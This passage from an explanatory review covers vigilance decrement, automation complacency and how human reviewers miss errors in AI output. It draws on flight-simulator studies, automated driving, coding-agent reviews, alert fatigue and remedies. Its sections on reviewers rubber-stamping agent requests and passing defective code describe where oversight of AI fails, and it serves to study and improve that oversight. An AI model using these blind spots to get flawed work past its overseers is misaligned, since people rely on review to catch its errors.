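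Becoming more reluctant to report cracks can even improve the inspector's overall accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 bottles are cracked, the inspector at first makes 16 misses and 144 false alarms, or 160 errors. After becoming more reluctant, the inspector makes 31 misses and 63 false alarms, or 94 errors. The second result is better unless a miss does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it probably would if the bottles held acid.

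### Does sensitivity fall?

The first researchers to apply the theory got conflicting results. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals over time but no less sensitive to them. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity among people watching for brief pauses in a moving clock hand.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone within a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and listened for one slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, but d′ fell only when people judged loudness at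 the faster rate.

See and colleagues (1995) concluded that sensitivity losses were much more widespread. Their meta-analysis covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last by a measure of how inconsistently people changed over time. The average effect was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. The great majority of conditions showed some loss. Because the divisor leaves out stable differences between people, these figures cannot be compared with the earlier Hedges' *g* values for human-AI teams.

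The meta-analysis also partly supported Parasuraman. When people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. The loss also rose with event rate when people judged letters or numbers without having to remember a standard, but not in the other two kinds of task.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many such losses are measurement errors. Observers in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to report a signal, their measured false-alarm rate can hardly fall. Suppose an inspector with a true d′ of 4 raises the cutoff, so that hits fall from 84% to 69%. The false-alarm rate should fall from 0.13% to 0.02%, but among 200 sound bottles the inspector would probably make no false alarms either time. The formula for d′ doesn't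 work with a rate of zero, so researchers may count zero false alarms as half of one, or 0.25%. The measured d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, although the inspector can see cracks as well as before.

To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional names of other creatures, which were easy to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and these lures, people had become more reluctant to report a target but no less sensitive. When they included all the other words, sensitivity appeared to fall.

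Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, replied that this experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks. But they accept that a measured loss may not be real. In a large dataset from Luna and colleagues, for example, sensitivity seemed to fall only among people who made almost no false alarms at the start of the task. See and colleagues' average may therefore be too high, and a new meta-analysis would have to exclude or correct studies with very few false alarms.

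### Lapses of attention

Observers may also stop paying attention altogether for a while. Suppose the inspector with 84% hits and 16% false alarms ignores a fifth of the bottles and never presses the button for them. Hits fall to 67% and false alarms to 13%, which gives a d′ of 1.6 and a *c* of 0.35. The inspector appears less sensitive and more reluctant to press the button, but still judges the bottles they look at as well as before.

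Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, so they can't separate three causes. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated them by analysing responses to signals of different strengths. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength usually gives an S-shaped curve. A more reluctant observer needs a stronger signal before responding, which shifts the curve sideways. A less sensitive observer distinguishes less sharply between weak and strong signals, which flattens the curve. Someone who isn't paying attention misses strong signals as well as weak ones, which lowers the top of the curve.

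McCarley and Yamani compared the curves of 99 young adults at the start and end of a visual task, and found evidence of all three changes. Later studies have mostly confirmed the greater reluctance and the lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of reluctance and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. In another replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to reluctance and lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reanalysing data from 553 people who did a different task.

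The strongest evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, an experiment with 356 people. They saw 40 pairs of small marks a minute against a flickering background and reported any pair whose marks were unusually far apart. The experimenters chose the speed and the background to make a loss of sensitivity more likely, but found decisive evidence that none occurred. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, and concluded that its statistical model was wrong.

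### A model of attentive and inattentive states

In newer work, researchers build lapses into a mathematical model of the observer. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four numbers for network activity. The numbers averaged 490 in normal periods and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20. Attacks occurred a fifth of the time, and participants pressed a key if they thought the four numbers together showed one.

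The model assumes that on each trial the person is either attentive or inattentive. An attentive person estimates the average of the four numbers, with some error, and presses the key if the estimate is above a cutoff. An inattentive person guesses. The chance of a press is

*P*(press) = (1 − *φ*) × Φ[(*R* − *κ*) ÷ *τ*] + *φ* × *π*,

where *R* is the true average of the four numbers, *κ* is the cutoff, *τ* is the size of the error in the person's estimate, *φ* is the share of trials on which the person is inattentive, and *π* is the chance that an inattentive person presses. The symbol Φ reverses *z*, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage.

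Gyles and colleagues fitted the model to data from 180 people and compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch. Inattention rose from 5% to 7% of trials, and the chance that people pressed while inattentive fell from 70% to 56%. People's estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, and their cutoff did not change. These changes were small and partly cancelled out, so hits fell by only about one percentage point, a drop that could have been due to chance.

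The high guess rate is puzzling because someone who is daydreaming would presumably press nothing. In the model, inattentive participants press the key on most trials, although attacks were uncommon. Some of the "lapses" may therefore come from pressing carelessly or misunderstanding the task.

The task may also matter. Experiments with symbols such as digits have given inconsistent results. Warm and colleagues found in 1984 that people became worse over time at spotting digit pairs that fitted a simple rule but better at spotting pairs that fitted a complicated one, though others failed to reproduce the improvement. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* applied the same kind of model to judgments about the position of a mark on a screen. Detection clearly fell, and in the model, greater reluctance, more lapses and a change in guessing accounted for the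 decline.

### Depleted resources

According to resource depletion theory, watching closely uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the observer can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this view in their 2008 paper "Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful". Helton (2015) calls it arguably the predominant explanation of the vigilance decrement. The theory predicts that sensitivity will fall over time, and faster when the task is harder or events come more quickly.

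Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the explanation that sustained attention uses up mental resources against a rival proposal that people doing monotonous tasks withdraw their effort and respond mindlessly. They had people do two types of vigilance task and used questionnaires to measure how demanding and stressful the work felt. The ratings were high, which favoured the first explanation and is hard to reconcile with the view that the tasks are too easy to hold people's attention. But the ratings show only that watching feels hard, and forcing oneself to attend to something dull may feel hard without using up any resources.

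The theory holds that the observer runs out of something that takes rest to replace, so it is also surprising that the decrement can begin within five minutes and that a telephone call can reduce it. Easier tasks sometimes produce larger decrements than harder ones. The recent evidence against a loss of sensitivity challenges the theory more directly, because the theory predicts one. It is hard to know how damaging any of these findings is because the theory does not specify what the resource is or how quickly people use it. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes the theory as at best "qualitative and vague".

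### Underload and mind-wandering

The opposite explanation is that the task demands too little. A monotonous watch leaves attention free, and people start thinking about something else. This predicts that they will have lapses in which they miss even obvious signals, and that these lapses will become more frequent as the watch goes on. The psychometric curves fit this prediction well, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) reports that off-task thought is linked to the decline in vigilance. But this association does not show which comes first, because people who are already struggling with the task might let their minds wander as a result.

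Underload alone can't easily explain why faster events make performance worse in some tasks, since a faster task leaves less time to daydream. In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) offer a version that avoids this problem. They suggest that people keep the same mental resources throughout but gradually lose control over them, so more drift to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers sooner on a demanding task because it needs more of those resources. The account also fits people's reports that watching is hard work, because keeping attention on the task takes effort.

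Gyles and colleagues point out that this theory and resource depletion both predict a gradual loss of sensitivity, because in both the task receives less and less of the observer's capacity. If later work confirms that sensitivity usually stays the same, that will be evidence against both theories and will suggest that people switch between watching properly and not watching at all, with little in between.

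### Rational withdrawal of effort

People may also watch less closely because they learn that signals are rare. Many participants begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, partly because signals are often more common during practice. As they learn the true rate, they have good reason to demand more evidence before reporting a signal.

Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that people began by reporting more signals than there were and that the excess shrank over time. The inspector described above follows the same pattern, pressing the button 228 times per 1,000 bottles at the start of the shift and 132 times after becoming more reluctant, when 100 are cracked. On this view, much of the decrement is people correcting a mistaken expectation of how common signals are, and it should be smaller if they know the true rate from the start.

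The cybersecurity experiment does not fit this prediction well. Half of the practice trials showed an attack, compared with a fifth of those in the main task, so people should have raised their cutoff as they learned the lower rate. But the cutoff did not change between the first four minutes and the last four. People may have adjusted within the first few minutes, especially since the experimenters had told them that attacks would be less frequent. Expectations also can't explain why people who have done the same monitoring job for years still show a decrement, though practice can reduce it.

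A more cautious observer should still report an obvious signal, so a change in expectations does not account for lapses either. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that observers repeatedly decide whether the display is worth attending to. Attending is tiring, and looking less may seem sensible if most looks reveal nothing. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) develops a related idea, that people's effort over a watch depends on the situation they believe they are in. But if people freely chose to withdraw their attention, Mackworth's urging should have had some effect. Feedback did have an effect, perhaps because it gave people something to gain from each look.

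These explanations can all be partly right, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single one will explain every case. The psychometric studies support changed expectations and lapses more than depletion. But the watch in the cybersecurity experiment lasted only 12 minutes, and resources might still run out during a two-hour watch like Mackworth's.

### Fatigue, complacency and rare signals

General fatigue is a loss of alertness from causes such as lack of sleep or a long day's work. It affects most tasks, and a tired person may perform badly from the first minute. The vigilance decrement can occur in a rested person and is specific to the task they have been doing. The two may still share some causes, because lack of sleep and time on task have similar effects on simple tests of reaction time.

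Complacency can't explain why Mackworth's participants missed more of the pointer's jumps as time went on, because they had no automation to trust.

In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even at the beginning of a task. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the signal. Signal detection theory shows why such misses need not be a sign of poor attention. If *p* is the prevalence and all errors are equally bad, an observer makes the fewest errors by setting the criterion at

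*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ d′.

Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 2 pays full attention and uses the criterion that minimizes errors. When half of the bottles are cracked, that criterion is 0 and the inspector finds 84% of the cracked bottles. When 10% are cracked, the criterion is 1.1 and the inspector finds 46%. When 2% are cracked, it is 1.9 and the inspector finds only 17%.

If a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the observer should replace (1 − *p*)/*p* with (1 − *p*)/(*k* × *p*). At a prevalence of 2%, an inspector should return to a criterion of 0 if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most dangerous in work such as cancer screening, where signals are rare but missing one can be fatal.

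Baddeley and Colquhoun examined the effects of both prevalence and time on task in a 1969 experiment. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six discs and looked for one slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one, depending on the condition. When larger discs were more common, people made more hits and more false alarms, which means they needed less evidence to report one. (Klein and Feltmate describe this shift as going the other way, probably by mistake.) People also became somewhat more reluctant to report a larger disc as the task went on, especially when larger discs were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

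An experimenter can separate the effect of signal prevalence from the vigilance decrement by comparing performance in the first few minutes of watches with different prevalences, then following each watch over time. A difference at the start suggests a prevalence effect, while a later decline at constant prevalence suggests the decrement. The distinction matters in practice because a rest break may restore an observer's attention but does not make signals more common.

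## Missed errors when people monitor AI

Mackworth's participants only had to watch a clock. An operator who monitors an AI system watches something that usually does the job well, often better than the operator could. The operator may also have other work to do at the same time. Both differences create new ways to miss an error, and many of these have little to do with how long the operator has been watching.

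### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. When designers think operators are unreliable, they automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody could automate and the job of checking that the automation works.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her half-hour limit is stricter than the evidence supports, since accuracy in Mackworth's experiment fell by only about 10% in the first 30 minutes.

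Her other main argument would hold even if people never tired of watching. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor to make the decisions, it may also be too poor to assess them. This applies less to some tasks, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't write a program to calculate tax might still be able to test one on a case where they know the right amount.

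Bainbridge also expected operators to lose the skills and knowledge they would need in an emergency, because they would rarely use them. Automation can make the emergency worse by compensating for a fault until it is too large to control, so she recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In a paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved more than three decades later.

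### When reliability never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people notice when an automated monitor fails. In two experiments, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while the automation watched for malfunctions.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people. In each ten-minute period there were 16 malfunctions, each of which moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from its usual position. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

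For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation would miss some malfunctions.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but people whose automation changed in reliability did better in every later period. They were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

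Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency. They suggest that when a system always behaves the same way, people settle on an opinion of it early and stop examining it. The rarity of failures is a less likely cause, because people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two. However, each of these groups had only about six people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

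Complacency also seems to require divided attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability changed. When there were other tasks, the experimenters asked participants to concentrate on those, so some neglect of the gauges was expected. But participants whose automation changed in reliability caught more failures without doing measurably worse at steering or managing fuel. The others could probably have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at those tasks, which supports calling their behaviour complacent.

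*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Watching the road in an automated car

Drivers of partly automated cars have a task closer to Mackworth's. The car steers itself, and the driver watches for hazards that its sensors might miss. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, predicted that drivers in a simulator would show a vigilance decrement. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the drivers spotted 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, and their reactions tended to slow along the way.

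In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to respond to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) in the trade magazine Auto Dealer Today. In *Warning* (2019), a Rice University press release about the follow-up, Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automated driving is completely reliable, but that the research shows they don't. If Bainbridge is right, many drivers are unable to stay alert in these conditions.

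A fall in detection during a single drive is consistent with a vigilance decrement. Detection figures alone don't show whether drivers became less able to recognise hazards, demanded more evidence before responding, or stopped watching for short periods. They also don't show how much of the decline comes from automation, because people who steer for themselves may become less attentive too. Measuring automation's effect would require comparing automated and manual driving on the same road with the same hazards.

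Researchers have also observed a vigilance decrement in automated work other than driving. Sawyer and colleagues found one in detecting computer intrusions, Rees and colleagues in operating partly automated trains, and Small and colleagues in industrial process control.

### Reviewing code written by an AI

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software with little human help. Its user can look at the finished code for as long as they want, rather than having to watch for a brief event. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python reviewed such code.

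Each participant used an agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in their work only after it had passed a set of automatic checks, which caught the visible failures but not the silent defects. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

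In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 9 of 12 for the refund defect to 1 of 12 for a program that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but the design ensured they would notice, because failed checks and a comment pointed to the problem and nobody could continue until the checks passed.

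The programmers' confidence in their solutions was almost no help in identifying missed defects. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for resolved ones.

Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes diagnosing and repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have revealed the missed defects. Participants also said they had checked more thoroughly when they resolved a defect (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49), but they gave this rating afterwards, and finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

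The share of silent defects that programmers resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that an operator needs to know the work to check it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users, one of whom said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". If that is common, people who rely on agents may gradually lose the skill they need to review the agents' work.

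### How the programmers missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in the code. Their counts show how far the review got in the 43 misses.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
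| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

Few participants accepted the code without further checking, but in 29 of the 43 misses they did not check any specific requirement of the task. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which adds no independent judgment.

The five people who produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it most resemble Mackworth's participants, who missed something that happened in front of them. In most of the other cases, no such event occurred. A reviewer who doesn't spot the mistake by reading the code has to choose a test that reveals it, which requires knowing what could go wrong as well as staying alert.

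Many of these misses fit the definition of automation bias given earlier, because participants relied on an automated cue, the passed checks, instead of looking for errors themselves. One participant said that when the checks and test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". It is harder to say whether participants were complacent, since that depends on how much checking the stakes warranted. Another participant said the tasks felt unimportant and they would check more when mistakes were serious. That was a reasonable decision in an experiment where a faulty program harmed nobody.

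### Performance over time

Participants did better as the session went on, whereas they should have done worse if a vigilance decrement had caused the misses. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They made additional checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second.

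Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions. One participant, who had thought all three were right, learned that one had failed and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Feedback and practice may have hidden some decline in attention, so the experiment can't rule out a vigilance decrement, but it gives no evidence of one. It also gives no evidence that people missed defects because defects were rare, since half of the programs that passed the checks contained one.

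Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure may prompt closer checking that fades after a single success. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the lower figure comes from only six people.

Another reason for caution is that a temporary increase in care after a failure would not explain a fall to 9%. Participants resolved 39% of defects when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, so their performance should have returned to about 39% as the effect faded. The fall could be due to chance, for example, or a correct program could have reassured people more than it would have if nothing had gone wrong.

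The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, then gives a *p*-value of about 0.14 for the difference between the groups, compared with the reported 0.023, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

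### Which misses are a vigilance decrement?

The term "vigilance decrement" is more useful if it applies only when detection falls during a watch while errors stay equally common and equally hard to find. By this standard, the simulated drives are good evidence of one if the late hazards were no harder to detect than the early ones. The flight simulator study mainly shows complacency, because people whose automation had constant reliability did poorly almost from the start, and the gap grew as the other group improved. Most of the programmers' misses came from checks that could not have revealed the defect.

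The causes can overlap. A tired programmer may settle for a general check because thinking of a better one takes effort, and a complacent driver's mind may wander sooner. But an organisation that treats every miss as a vigilance decrement will choose the wrong remedy for many of them. For example, a rest break may help a driver who has been watching the road for 40 minutes, but it won't make a programmer think of testing a refund.

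### The effort of reporting an error

People may also accept an error because reporting it is more work. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged one.

People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. In signal detection terms, they may have demanded more evidence before reporting an error. They may also have looked less carefully because they knew that finding an error would mean more work. Either way, this small change to the form weakened the human check, although it would have seemed sensible to anyone who wanted reviewers to fix the errors they found.

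Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Participants sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Scepticism should help most when errors are common. If the AI were almost always right, a reviewer who doubted everything could do more harm by rejecting correct figures than good by catching wrong ones. The finding is also a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them better reviewers.

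A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, just as Mackworth failed to improve performance by urging people to pay attention. It also did not matter whether the AI's figures in the first three tables were all correct or all wrong. This result does not fit well with the idea that people form an opinion of a system early and then stop examining it. But an important difference between the experiments is that reviewers of extracted figures had to decide about each one, whereas people in the flight simulator could neglect the gauges without deciding anything.

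### Alarms and requests for approval

A system can interrupt the operator when something needs attention, so the operator does not have to watch constantly. Bainbridge thought such an automatic alarm necessary, but it works only if people continue to believe it.

In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, according to research cited by Conklin, Gao and North (2026) in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. Intensive-care nurses may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, and false alarms measurably slow their response to real ones. A 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells security software, found that computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

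People in these jobs learn which alerts are nearly always harmless and begin to ignore them. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational, but catastrophic when a rare real alert arrives. It is the opposite of the complacency seen in the flight-simulator experiments, because the operator has learned to distrust the automation, but both can leave an error unexamined.

Hospitals and other employers can make either problem worse. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people involved with AI in English healthcare, including six clinicians. He started from a framework based on an investigation of a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber self-driving car. One risk in the framework is "invisible automation", in which an organisation has no adequate way to keep people aware of what a highly automated system is doing. On this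 view, an employer that tells a nurse or a test driver to pay attention also has to provide displays, alerts and procedures that give them something useful to attend to.

Coding agents interrupt their users too, for example to ask permission to run a command. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they approved commands without examining them. Others watched videos or did something else while the agent worked, then looked only at the result. One person pointed out that even a long exchange can be thoughtless if the user mostly answers "yes" or "no" and asks the agent to fix whatever didn't work.

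These interviews show that the habit exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers asked specifically for occasions when people had accepted AI output without evaluating it closely. Approval rates would also be hard to interpret. If 2% of an agent's requests are harmful and a user approves 98% of all requests, the user may have refused every harmful request or refused only safe ones. A researcher would need to know which requests were harmful to tell these cases apart.

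Some interviewees had checked an agent's work at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. That can be sensible, but a series of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of its outputs has about an 8% chance of producing 50 correct ones in a row. The successes also count as evidence only if the user would have noticed a mistake. Someone who checks only whether a program runs will miss any defect that doesn't stop it from running, and will count the program as another success.

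### Fewer errors, worse detection

A better AI makes fewer errors, but operators may also detect a smaller share of the errors that remain. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs from each of two AI systems. The weaker one is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator detects 80% of its errors. The better one is wrong 1% of the time, but the operator has become less watchful and detects only 40%.

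| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the operator detects | 40 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 6 |
| Outputs reviewed for each error detected | 25 | 250 |

The better AI makes five times fewer errors, but only 40% fewer get through. If *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate and *d* the share of errors that the operator detects, the number that get through is

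*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

In the example, *e* falls to a fifth of its earlier value, but the share of errors that the operator misses, 1 − *d*, triples from 20% to 60%, so three-fifths as many errors get through as before. A smaller improvement in the AI could let more errors through. If its error rate fell from 5% to 2% and detection still dropped to 40%, 12 errors would get through instead of 10.

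The operator also contributes much less. Without any review, the better AI would let 10 errors through, the same number as the weaker AI with a careful reviewer. Preventing four of those errors takes 1,000 reviews, so reviewing is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than the effort of 250 reviews. That effort may be easy to justify for cancer scans but not for restaurant recommendations.

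The drop from 80% to 40% is invented. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to expect some decline in detection when errors become rarer, but the small flight-simulator experiment found no difference between people who had two failures to catch every ten minutes and those who had seven. If the operator still caught 80% of errors, only two of the better AI's errors would get through. An organisation that measures its AI's accuracy but not its reviewers' detection rate cannot tell whether the number of missed errors is closer to two or to six.

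## Tested remedies for missed errors in monitoring

Remedies for missed errors can change the operator's state, the task, the interface or who does the monitoring. Psychologists developed most of them by studying people who watched for simple targets without AI. The results may not apply to people who review an AI's work, because finding an error there can take knowledge as well as attention.

### Better detection or more alarms

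People may catch more errors because they are better at telling errors from correct output (higher sensitivity) or because they are more willing to report them (a lower response criterion). Greater willingness to report also produces more false alarms, though it can still be worthwhile.

The inspector in the earlier example has a d′ of 2 and checks 1,000 bottles, of which 100 are cracked. With the criterion that minimises errors, the inspector finds 46 of the cracked bottles and wrongly rejects 16 sound ones. If a manager convinces the inspector that a quarter of the bottles are cracked, the best criterion for that rate is 0.55 instead of 1.1, and the inspector finds 67 cracked bottles and wrongly rejects 55 sound ones. The inspector finds 21 more cracked bottles but wrongly rejects 39 more sound ones, and is no better at telling the two apart. To find 67 cracked bottles and still reject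 only 16 sound ones, the inspector would need a d′ of about 2.55.

When people miss targets because targets are rare, the reason is usually a high criterion, meaning that they require a lot of evidence before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People required far more evidence when targets were rare than when about half of the displays contained one (Hedges' *g* = 1.80). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not differ reliably (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, but the criterion clearly changed more than sensitivity did. It may be worth accepting more false alarms to reduce misses of this kind.

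### Breaks, stimulants and electrical stimulation

Rest breaks and rotation between operators address the decline in performance over time on task. Mackworth found that a half-hour break could restore performance, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit would mean changing operators about every half hour. But a break can at best return people to their starting level. In one of the laboratory tasks described earlier, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. Perfectly scheduled breaks would recover those ten points, but people would still miss about 15% of signals, as they did at the start. Each change of operator also brings in someone who may not know what the system has just been doing.

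The evidence for stimulants is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review, distinguishes executive vigilance (noticing rare signals) from arousal vigilance (staying quick to respond). In one study it cites, caffeine improved arousal vigilance and moderate exercise reduced the decline in executive vigilance. In another, light exercise helped executive vigilance but vigorous exercise did not. Methylphenidate, a prescription stimulant, reduced self-reported fatigue. These findings don't show that coffee helps an operator find an AI's mistakes, because someone who responds faster to an alarm may still miss an error that doesn't trigger one.

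Researchers have also tried transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. The same review cites eight studies, with electrodes over several parts of the head, in which tDCS had no effect on executive vigilance. Other studies found benefits, including a higher hit rate in one and better accuracy in another. A higher hit rate could mean only that participants were more willing to report signals.

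Differences in method might explain the conflict, but nobody has identified which ones matter. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* (2024) analysed 93 effects from 15 vigilance studies. The direction of the current, the brain region and the side of the head were not clearly related to the results. Using more electrodes was associated with slightly better results, but two studies with an unusual ten-electrode design may account for that. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement* that the best time to start the current is also unresolved.

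Results from patients are no more settled. A 2020 meta-analysis, *Efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation on cognitive functioning in brain disorders*, found that tDCS improved performance on attention and vigilance tasks compared with sham stimulation, with an effect size of 0.27, or 0.20 without one outlying study. This average, from 980 patients, combines many kinds of attention task. *Targeted non-invasive brain stimulation boosts attention and modulates contralesional brain networks* (2024) examined vigilance decrement in stroke patients and found that stimulation made no difference to it. Given this evidence, employers have no good reason to use brain stimulation on their operators.

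### Feedback

Telling people how they were doing reduced the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiment. But when errors are rare, people can also learn from feedback that there is almost nothing to find. If 2% of cases contain an error and a reviewer learns the right answer after each case, they will be told nearly every time that the case was fine.

Caruso and colleagues found across studies that the shift towards answering "absent" was 0.97 larger when people had feedback after every trial than when they had none (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways, but some experiments have compared the two directly. Song and Wolfe found that people watching for road hazards showed the low-prevalence effect only when they received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells.

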